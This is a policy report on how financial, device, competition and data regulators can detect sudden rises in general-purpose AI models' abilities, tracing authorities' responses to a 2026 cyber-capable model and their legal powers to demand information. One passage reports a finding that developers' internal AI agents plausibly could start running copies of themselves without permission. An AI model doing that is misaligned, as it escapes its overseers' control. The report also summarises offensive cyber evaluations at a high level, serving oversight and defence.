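# How financial, medical, competition and data regulators can detect capability jumps in general-purpose AI models they do not license

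## What a capability jump is and why sector regulators may miss it

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can carry out many kinds of task without separate training for each. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and others call it a foundation model. One model may draft letters, write computer code, summarise a patient's notes and answer a bank customer's question about a mortgage. The company that trains the model and controls its updates is its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known developers, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai also publish strong models.

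Banks, medical device makers, retailers and public bodies now build on general-purpose AI models. Each answers to at least one sector regulator, meaning an authority with a mandate over one industry or one area of law. The models' developers generally need no licence from these regulators, yet a developer can change the risks in banking or medicine with a single release, perhaps without realising it. The regulator has to notice the change and respond with powers that legislators wrote for banks, scanners, cartels and databases.

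### From developer to customer

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant. An AI developer trained the underlying model and keeps its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, on computers it controls. A cloud supplier such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out the machines and often resells access to the model. The bank, or a software company working for it, writes a program that sends customers' questions to the model along with instructions and some of the bank's documents, then passes the answers back to the customers, who see only the bank's name.

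The developer has its own pre-release test results, the cloud supplier sees traffic, and the bank knows how its assistant handles mortgage questions. The regulator ordinarily hears from the bank. A model that has become much better at breaking into computer networks may answer mortgage questions exactly as before, so a bank can test its product carefully and have nothing to report.

Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, modify it and run it privately without the developer or a cloud supplier knowing. A closed model is one whose weights stay private.

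### Where the licences stop

Bank supervisors license institutions and treat a general-purpose model as something a bank buys. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, authorises banks and insurers and supervises their capital, management and ability to withstand disruption. Bailey (2026), writing to Parliament's Treasury Committee as Governor of the Bank of England, therefore placed the duty on firms to identify and manage risks from outside suppliers that support their important services. Financial authorities can also oversee a supplier directly, as a critical third party, when many firms depend on it. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee now looks at AI providers as companies whose compromise or shutdown could disrupt many firms at once. This concern is about break-ins and interruptions, but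 a model can acquire a new ability while running securely and without interruption.

Device regulators license products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the statutory definition of a device. A diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model may therefore need authorisation while the model itself does not. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but as of June 2026 apparently none of them used generative AI. It also judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, which suits a scanner better than a model that someone else updates. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. One of its ideas is a confidential file that a model's developer could voluntarily submit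 to the agency. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compared the developer to a gel capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe, even though the FDA must understand the capsule before it can assess the drug inside.

Competition and data protection authorities, by contrast, license almost no one. A competition authority investigates cartels and abuses of market power, and reviews some mergers in advance. A data protection authority polices how organisations collect and use personal information. Both have jurisdiction over AI developers, as they do over most companies, which on paper gives them more direct power over a developer than a bank supervisor has. But those powers apply to conduct, such as an agreement between rivals or an unlawful use of someone's records, so they don't cover a new ability until somebody uses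 it.

### Four forms of capability jump

A capability jump is a marked rise, over a short time, in what a model can do or in who can make it do so. Whether a rise counts as marked depends on the baseline. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability, and found that the best models had gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, tracks hacking separately by measuring the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The next two models AISI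 reported on substantially exceeded both trends.

Those two were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in April 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158.2 on the general index, against 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two months earlier. That gain is no faster than the usual pace, though the margins of error are several points wide. A bank supervisor who watched only the general index would have had little reason to pay closer attention in April. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

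The first form of jump is **a new release**, such as Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. It is the easiest to notice because it comes with a name, a date and usually some test results.

**A silent update** is a change to a model behind an unchanged product name or access point, made without notifying users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists as one advantage of open weights that providers cannot change or retire a model once it is in use. Users of closed models have no such assurance. Because silent updates leave little public trace, the available example is mild. Epoch AI's data contain two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, with scores of 126.0 and 121.8. The score fell, the margins overlap, and OpenAI gave the versions separate identifiers, so this was not a hidden capability jump. But a supervisor who had recorded only "GPT-4" could not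 have told which version a bank was using.

The third form, **better elicitation**, needs no change to the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show the full extent of an ability, through prompts, tools or further training. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, succeeded at half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When the testers re-ran its failures with a budget of ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, because re-running only the failures cannot lower a score, though attackers can also retry failed tasks.

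**Wider access** is the fourth form, in which lower prices or open weights let more people use capabilities that some models already had. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 on the Firefox browser (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Fixes for Firefox's security flaws become public before users receive the updated browser, and a fix reveals where the flaw is. For six Firefox releases, GLM 5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks that need one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 per release.

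### How fast abilities become cheap and public

Three months before that test, Bailey had named cost and restricted access among the things that still held attackers back. Both are weakening quickly.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on an exam in PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price falls fastest at the start, by 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Most of the fall may therefore be over before a regulator has worked out what the ability means.

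Other estimates are lower; *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye's tests also cover mathematics, science and games, and the two call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. AISI's cyber results are a more direct check. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference at list prices. However, these tasks are presumably among the easier ones.

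The lag of open-weight models is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI measured it on its own general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) looked only at hacking, as AISI did.

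| Source | Ability | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 64 days (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo), when the weights came out | November and December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 | July 2026 |

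How far open models lag behind closed ones depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI added that its own figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026 as quickly.

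Still, regulators can plan around a lag of four to seven months. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before the same ability is available without the same safeguards. The lag begins when the closed model is released, so a regulator that takes three months to hear of a jump and understand it has one to four months left.

### Two exposures

A sector can be exposed to a model in two ways. In the first, the model is part of a regulated firm's product, such as the bank's chat assistant or a device that drafts a radiologist's report. If the model changes, the product may change too. The firm gets the model through contracts, and a regulator can at least ask the firm which model it uses and what it has tested.

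In the second case, an outsider uses the model to attack or exploit the sector, for example to steal from a payment system or to re-identify people in anonymised health records. No contract connects the outsider to a regulated firm. A bank is fully exposed even if it uses no AI, so switching off its own assistant would not reduce this exposure.

Bailey's letter is mostly about outsiders. He was particularly concerned that banks share suppliers and software components, so one flaw could expose many banks at once. He also described harm that requires no attacker. If AI finds far more flaws than before, firms and suppliers must repair their systems faster and more often, and hurried repairs cause errors and outages. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", as the moment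 when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The flaws affected users of the software whether or not they had ever bought an AI model.

### Four steps of detection

A sector regulator detects a jump in four steps: it receives a signal, attributes it to a model, judges what it means for the sector, and acts.

A signal can be a published test, an incident report, a supplier's notice or an odd pattern in market data. The Firefox test was an informative signal because it was public and the model was named. A real attack on a bank would show the technique and perhaps the damage, but very little about which model had helped. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models on private systems where no one can monitor them. The developer of a closed model may have logs that would show whether it was used in the attack, but a bank supervisor does not.

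Test results alone are not enough to judge what a capability means for a sector. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. These simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Bailey therefore declined to conclude that models could reliably break into well-defended institutions, but warned that models had overcome earlier limits faster than many experts expected. Judging the risk to real banks requires someone who knows how banks defend themselves, and model testers seldom do.

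A sector regulator can respond to a capability jump by telling the firms it supervises to repair flaws sooner, rehearse recovery or withdraw a product. It can do most of this without knowing which model is responsible, since faster repairs help against all of them. The regulator needs to identify the model when the remedy lies with the developer, who can restrict a closed model, restore an earlier version or cut off a user. Once the weights are public, the developer loses those options, and the regulator can only work on the firms' own defences.

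## How financial authorities learned what Claude Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had spent a few weeks searching widely used software with the model and had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

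Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Many of the partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks, so a few private companies knew about the jump in capability before most financial regulators did.

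### What AISI's tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested Mythos before its release, and it published the results within about a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

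The other kind is the simulated network attack. Mythos was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit.

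In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the corporate attack could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck because no earlier model had completed that simulation. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* adds that Anthropic's partners also received the stronger version. A supervisor who had read only the April evaluation would have had an outdated score for a model that still had the same name.

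OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. In one reverse-engineering exercise, which required working out how a program operates without its source code, it took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to do what takes a human expert about 12 hours. On 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison linked to the evaluation and noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available (Willison, 2026). By then AISI's shorter tasks were too easy to measure either model properly. Mythos solved the six longest of them on every attempt, even with a tight token limit.

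### The first 91 days

The table counts days from the announcement.

| Date (2026) | Day | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of the largest US banks in person |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada and Canadian Finance Ministry | Discussed Mythos with banks |
| 15 April | 8 | British government | Wrote an open letter to business leaders |
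| 15 April | 8 | European Central Bank (ECB) | Was gathering information and preparing questions for banks, according to a source |
| 22 April | 15 | Bank of England's industry group | Met and declared the sector "prepared" |
| 29 April | 22 | Canada's banking regulator | Emailed technology and risk chiefs at banks and insurers |
| 15 May | 38 | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and UK Treasury | Issued a joint statement on what firms should do |
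| 7 July | 91 | Bank of England | Published its assessment in the *Financial Stability Report* |

**The United States** moved first because its officials already knew what the model could do. A source quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials and key companies on the model's abilities before releasing it. Anthropic also told CNBC that it had been in discussions with the government's cybersecurity agency and with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called a meeting at short notice with the heads of Citigroup, Morgan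 Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, many of whom were already in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group.

The banks themselves were a second source of warning. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had told Bessent that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. The warning apparently helped persuade Bessent to take a larger part in AI policy. But it was about advanced models in general, so the Treasury would not have learned from it that a particular model could now finish a 32-step attack.

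Britain could rely on AISI's evaluation. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for government warnings of attacks, but they asked nothing of Anthropic. The following week, the telecoms regulator Ofcom cited the same evaluation in writing to operators but called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions have some basis, since AISI saw continued improvement on short exercises and significant improvement on long attacks. Still, a bank and a telephone company could have formed different ideas of how large the jump was.

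The Bank of England used AISI's results and its own conversations. Bailey listed the Bank's sources as regulated firms, AI providers, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence. He also told MPs in July that he had talked to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how the model's progress had surprised the company (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

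The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had less information. Its supervisors were gathering more and would ask about banks' preparedness through their regular contacts, with no special meeting of chief executives, according to a source cited in Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). A few days later, a banking source told Reuters that the questions had begun. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that some European regulators complained about a lack of information, because most could not test the model and judge the threat for themselves. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said she didn't think a governance framework for such models existed.

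**Canada's** banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took the unusual step of naming Claude Mythos in an email warning to banks. The email said that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). OSFI included good-practice advice, but officials blacked out parts of the email before releasing it to Reuters in July. OSFI wrote three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and two weeks after the British letter, so it could have reached its judgement from published material alone.

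### Which banks could use the model

American banks got Mythos first. Bank of America had access from the start, according to a source cited in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026). By 21 April, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed that they had access too, and a source said the same of Citigroup. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access.

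That same day Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, objected publicly. He wanted to prevent misuse of the technology but also argued that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Some banks without access had similar doubts about JPMorganChase's head start. A bank that can scan its systems with the best available model finds flaws earlier and may also learn to use the model for other work before its competitors do.

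Not every European bank agreed. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, told journalists that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. The case for limits is that each additional user adds another way the model could leak. The Bank of England itself later named abuse of trusted access as one way criminals might get hold of these models. But this argument is stronger against giving the model to every bank than against giving it to a few supervisors, who need it to judge the risk to everyone else.

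The British government had early access to test results, but British banks had to wait for the model. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions* reported that Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, had promised them access. On 29 May, 52 days after the announcement, Bailey told Bloomberg TV that they still did not have it, Reuters reported. He said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis and that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration".

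On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries the company had previously neglected, but doesn't mention banking. Later that month, US export controls took Mythos offline for a time. In July Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability strategy, told MPs that firms were testing "those types of capabilities" on their own systems. He did not name a model, so it is unclear when British banks first used Mythos.

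### The Bank of England's July assessment

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, contains the most detailed public analysis by a financial authority. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that rapid progress in the most capable models had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and disrupted operations. Bailey's letter to Parliament followed on 9 July.

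The Bank acknowledged limits in the evidence. It noted that AISI's simulations had no defenders, and it cited work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR had found that leading developers' internal AI agents plausibly had the means to start running copies of themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. METR had not directly tested hacking, as the Bank conceded, but the Bank took the finding as a sign that models still struggle to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions. Bailey added at the July hearing that an attacker can't use Mythos without a good deal of preparation.

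The Bank compared this with the results defenders were already getting. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published 26 software vulnerabilities in its May update instead of the usual handful, and AI models had found most of the 26. Attackers with the same tools might find flaws at a similar rate.

Bailey's letter was perhaps too reassuring about access. He said that the most powerful forms of these models were restricted to trusted partners, but GPT-5.5, which AISI rated as comparable to Mythos, had been on general sale since April. The only barriers meant to stop its users from carrying out attacks were safeguards that the Bank itself called "not fully reliable".

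The Bank described three scenarios, which differ in how much the models improve, how quickly attackers get them and how quickly firms adapt:

- In the best case, attackers gain little and defenders adapt quickly, so the backlog of unrepaired flaws stays roughly stable. Firms still have to repair software constantly and come to depend on a few AI developers for their defence.
- In the middle case, models improve but still cannot reliably break into well-defended targets. Large firms cope, while a small supplier, a common piece of software or a telecoms network fails and disrupts many institutions at once.
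- In the worst case, attackers get much better models quickly, through leaks or open weights, and firms fall behind. The same flaw may then let attackers into several institutions, or force them to install repairs that nobody has tested properly. Disruption could reach payments, trading and settlement.

Even the best case involves much faster patching than before, and therefore more mistakes, so the Bank's advice did not depend on which scenario was most likely.

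The Bank was considering measures for more severe disruption than it had planned for. Its cyber stress tests, in which firms and authorities work through a hypothetical attack, would probably give more weight to several firms or technology suppliers failing at once. It asked whether some critical systems should be capable of a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything on clean machines in an isolated environment. This would help a bank that no longer trusts any of its systems, though a full rebuild may take too long for a payment service. The other proposal, a stand-in facility, would address that problem by providing a minimum service while the main system is down. The Bank also considered having firms share information and defences more closely across the industry, and wanted the government to finish designating critical third parties. Most of these measures were still under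 review in July.

### Why data on banks' own AI use showed nothing

On 1 April, six days before the announcement, the Financial Policy Committee had said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk. Bruce (2026) reported that it also warned the risk could rise rapidly as adoption increased. The statement about deployment was probably correct, and Mythos did not make it wrong, because the new danger came from what outsiders might do to banks with such a model.

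The Committee's review in early 2026 did cover this possibility. It examined AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and the external cyber threat. Surveys and supervisory returns on AI adoption can help with the first three, but not with the external threat, because AI developers and criminal groups do not submit returns to the Bank of England.

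Even a complete register of the AI systems in British banks, updated daily, would have had no entry for Mythos on 7 April or 29 May. A similar register in the United States might have shown JPMorganChase trying out an unreleased model for security work, and an alert examiner could have asked why. But the entry would have shown only that the bank was using the model, and the examiner would still have needed test results to learn that it outperformed all earlier ones.

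Opinion surveys did not reveal the jump in capability either. In the Bank's systemic risk survey for the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents put cyberattack among their top five concerns, but they answered before developers announced the new models. Firms had worried about hacking for years, so a high figure could not show that anything had just changed.

Members of the Treasury Committee pressed Bailey on whether existing rules for AI in finance were still good enough. He made the same distinction, saying that the cyber threat from the newest models and the risks of banks' own AI use both mattered but had to be kept separate.

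### Did existing supervision work quickly?

US officials warned the largest banks on the day of the announcement, and the British government wrote to businesses eight days later. The ECB used its ordinary dialogue with banks and the Bank of England used a standing industry group, so neither had to wait for new powers. Kendall and Jarvis could give early advice without much detail about the model, because they recommended the same basic precautions that work against human hackers. Firms could start on those at once.

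The later steps are less impressive. On 22 April the Bank's industry group of financial firms and public authorities declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). British banks could not run the model on their own systems at the time. By July Bailey was asking whether firms' current recovery standard was still adequate, which is hard to reconcile with the group's confidence in April.

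The joint statement of 15 May told firms to find and repair flaws faster, keep track of the outside software they depend on, restrict access to their networks and be ready to recover. It also warned that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do. But an FCA note published with it says the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations, so the statement gave a bank that already met the existing rules little more than a reason to act faster.

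Newer models came out before the authorities published their responses. GPT-5.5 was on general sale at least 15 days before the joint statement. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, four weeks before the *Financial Stability Report*, though Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes its gains on cyber tests as modest. The Bank's report put the lag of open-weight models at perhaps four to eight months. On that estimate, a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos could be expected between early August and early December, which left firms one to five months to act on the Bank's full assessment. Counting from 7 April also understates the authorities' delay, because Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for weeks.

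### How much depended on Anthropic's choice to disclose

Almost everything in the timeline started with Anthropic, which briefed US officials, announced the model and let AISI test it before release. AISI then supplied the evidence for the ministers' letter and much of the evidence for the Bank's report. If Anthropic had kept quiet in April, the Treasury would have had only the banks' general worries about advanced models, and the Bank of England would have had only its statement of 1 April.

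Financial authorities could not have relied on disclosure alone, because a developer has reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported, and a reputation for having the most powerful model presumably helps a company attract investors. A senior European banker said in April that the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Epoch AI noted sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests. This casts doubt on whether Mythos was unique, but little doubt on whether a jump had occurred, because AISI found that both models far exceeded its earlier trend. British authorities could check Anthropic's claims through AISI, but most European regulators had no similar way to check them.

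AISI had published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 by 30 April, so if Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, regulators could have learned of a comparable ability from another developer's model about three weeks later than they did. That fairly short delay counts against the view that everything depended on one company's goodwill. But the delay would be short only if a rival soon released an equally capable model and someone competent tested it. Neither would help with a model that its developer keeps for internal use, or with an ability that the developer has not noticed. Bailey told MPs that the people who run Anthropic and OpenAI had been surprised by how fast their models advanced.

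## Legal powers to demand information from model developers

Regulators can use their information powers, which are legal rights to compel documents, data or answers, to avoid relying on a developer's goodwill. Most of the evidence of a capability jump is in the developer's files, such as test results, version logs and researchers' first messages about a model doing something new. Financial and device regulators get access to those files mainly through the firms they supervise. Competition, consumer and data protection authorities can demand information from the developer directly, but their requests must fall within their own area of law.

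### British financial regulators

Section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA to send a bank or other authorised firm a written notice requiring specified information within a reasonable period. An officer with written authorisation can demand it without delay. The regulator must reasonably need the information for its work, but it doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing.

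Section 165 also covers companies connected to the firm, such as members of its corporate group, and a few kinds of outside supplier. Either regulator can demand information in writing from anyone who provides a service to an insurer. The section does not list banks' suppliers, so a developer that sells its model to a life insurer is easier to question than one that sells the same model to a high-street bank.

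Section 165A, also in the Act's *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, fills much of this gap. It lets the PRA demand information from any person who provides "any service" to an authorised firm, and the PRA's *Financial Stability and Market Confidence Sourcebook* gave a software supplier as an example. According to the Bank of England's *Statement of Policy*, the PRA can use the power only if it considers that the information is, or might be, relevant to the stability of some aspect of the financial system. Evidence that a model can finish a 32-step network attack would surely qualify. The PRA normally has to give reasons and hear objections first, unless it needs the information urgently.

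If a developer sells a chat model to any British bank, the PRA could apparently ask it about an unreleased model too, because the section's wording does not limit questions to the service the bank buys. The section is harder to apply to developers with no direct customer in the sector. A bank that rents a model through Amazon's cloud gets its service from Amazon, and the developer could argue that it serves only Amazon. Z.ai provides no service to a bank that downloads GLM 5.3, or to a criminal who uses the model against the bank.

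Under section 166, either regulator can make a firm commission a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person, or can appoint the expert itself. The firm's suppliers must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so. An expert in model testing could therefore examine the model behind a bank's product with some legal backing. But the report must concern the bank's affairs, and it usually takes months.

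### The US device regulator

The FDA's powers are tied to medical devices. Its inspectors can enter places where companies make or store devices, and since 2022 the agency has been able to demand device records without visiting. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, generally within 30 days, or within five working days when a serious risk needs urgent action. The FDA can also order a postmarket study of some higher-risk devices. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months from the order to start the study. Fifteen months is more than twice AISI's longest current estimate of the open-weight lag.

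None of these powers clearly reaches a company that trains a general-purpose model but makes no medical device. The device maker must answer, but it can hand over only what it knows, so if its contract with the developer gives it no right to test results, it has none to give the FDA. Incident reports may also miss a capability jump, because a model that becomes better at hacking or chemistry may cause no injury or malfunction in a device that reads chest scans.

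### Authorities that can write to the developer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can order most businesses to answer written questions about their conduct and practices, even when it does not suspect a violation. In January 2024 it used this power, which comes from section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI partnerships. The companies had 45 days to reply, and the FTC's staff published a report about a year later.

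The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena, when it investigates a possible violation. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation, and the recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. In November 2023 the commissioners authorised the use of these demands in investigations of AI products for ten years, so the threshold for issuing one is fairly low in practice. The FTC can send a demand to any person or organisation that may hold relevant information, including a nonprofit that tests models.

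Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can compel answers in a cartel or abuse case only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. In a formal market study, it can compel them without suspecting a breach. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets the CMA require a company with strategic market status to perform a specified demonstration or test. The CMA gives this status to firms with entrenched power in a digital market, and gave it to Google for search in October 2025. A test could produce evidence that no existing document contains, but it must be relevant to the CMA's work on digital markets.

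The European Commission can request information from companies in an antitrust investigation or a sector inquiry. To enforce the Digital Markets Act, it can also demand access to algorithms and information about testing. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demands to HeidelbergCement and other cement makers because the reasons given were too brief and general for an investigation that had run for years. A letter asking a model developer for "anything new" would probably be vulnerable to the same challenge.

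Data protection authorities have the most broadly worded powers. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them order an organisation that handles personal data to provide any information they require for their tasks. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has an equivalent, the information notice. Developers train models on personal data and process users' conversations, so these powers cover most of them. However, requests must concern data protection. An authority can ask whether a model has become better at identifying people from anonymised records, but would have trouble justifying a question about attacks on industrial equipment.

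| Power | Who must answer | Trigger | Time to answer | Developer abroad | Sharing with other regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA and FCA, section 165 | Authorised firms, connected companies, some suppliers | Reasonable need | Reasonable period, or at once | Mostly through the firm | For purposes set by law |
| PRA, section 165A | Service providers to authorised firms, among others | Possible relevance to stability | Set in the notice | Uncertain without a UK presence | For purposes set by law |
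| PRA and FCA, section 166 | Authorised firms and their groups; suppliers must help | Need for an expert report | Usually months | Through the firm | For purposes set by law |
| FDA | Device makers; importers and hospitals for some incidents | Inspection, incident or study order | 5 working days to 30 days for incidents; years for some studies | Device makers, yes; model developers, generally no | Federal agencies, with limits on trade secrets |
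| FTC, section 6(b) | Most businesses, but not banks | None beyond a proper purpose | 45 days in 2024 | Yes, if active in US commerce | Law enforcement agencies, in confidence |
| FTC, civil investigative demand | Anyone with relevant information | Investigation of a possible violation | Set in the demand | Yes, but harder to enforce | Law enforcement agencies, in confidence |
| CMA | Anyone with relevant information | Suspected breach, market study or digital markets work | Set in the notice | Yes, if under investigation or active in the UK | For purposes set by law |
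| European Commission, antitrust | Companies and their associations | Suspected breach or sector inquiry | Set in the request | Yes, but harder to enforce without an EU presence | Mainly national competition authorities |
| EU data protection authorities | Organisations that handle personal data | Need for their tasks | Set in the order | Yes, where the GDPR applies | Each other; otherwise national law decides |
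| UK data protection authority | The same; anyone, if it suspects a breach | Reasonable need | Usually at least 28 days; 24 hours if urgent | Yes, where UK data law applies | With lawful authority |

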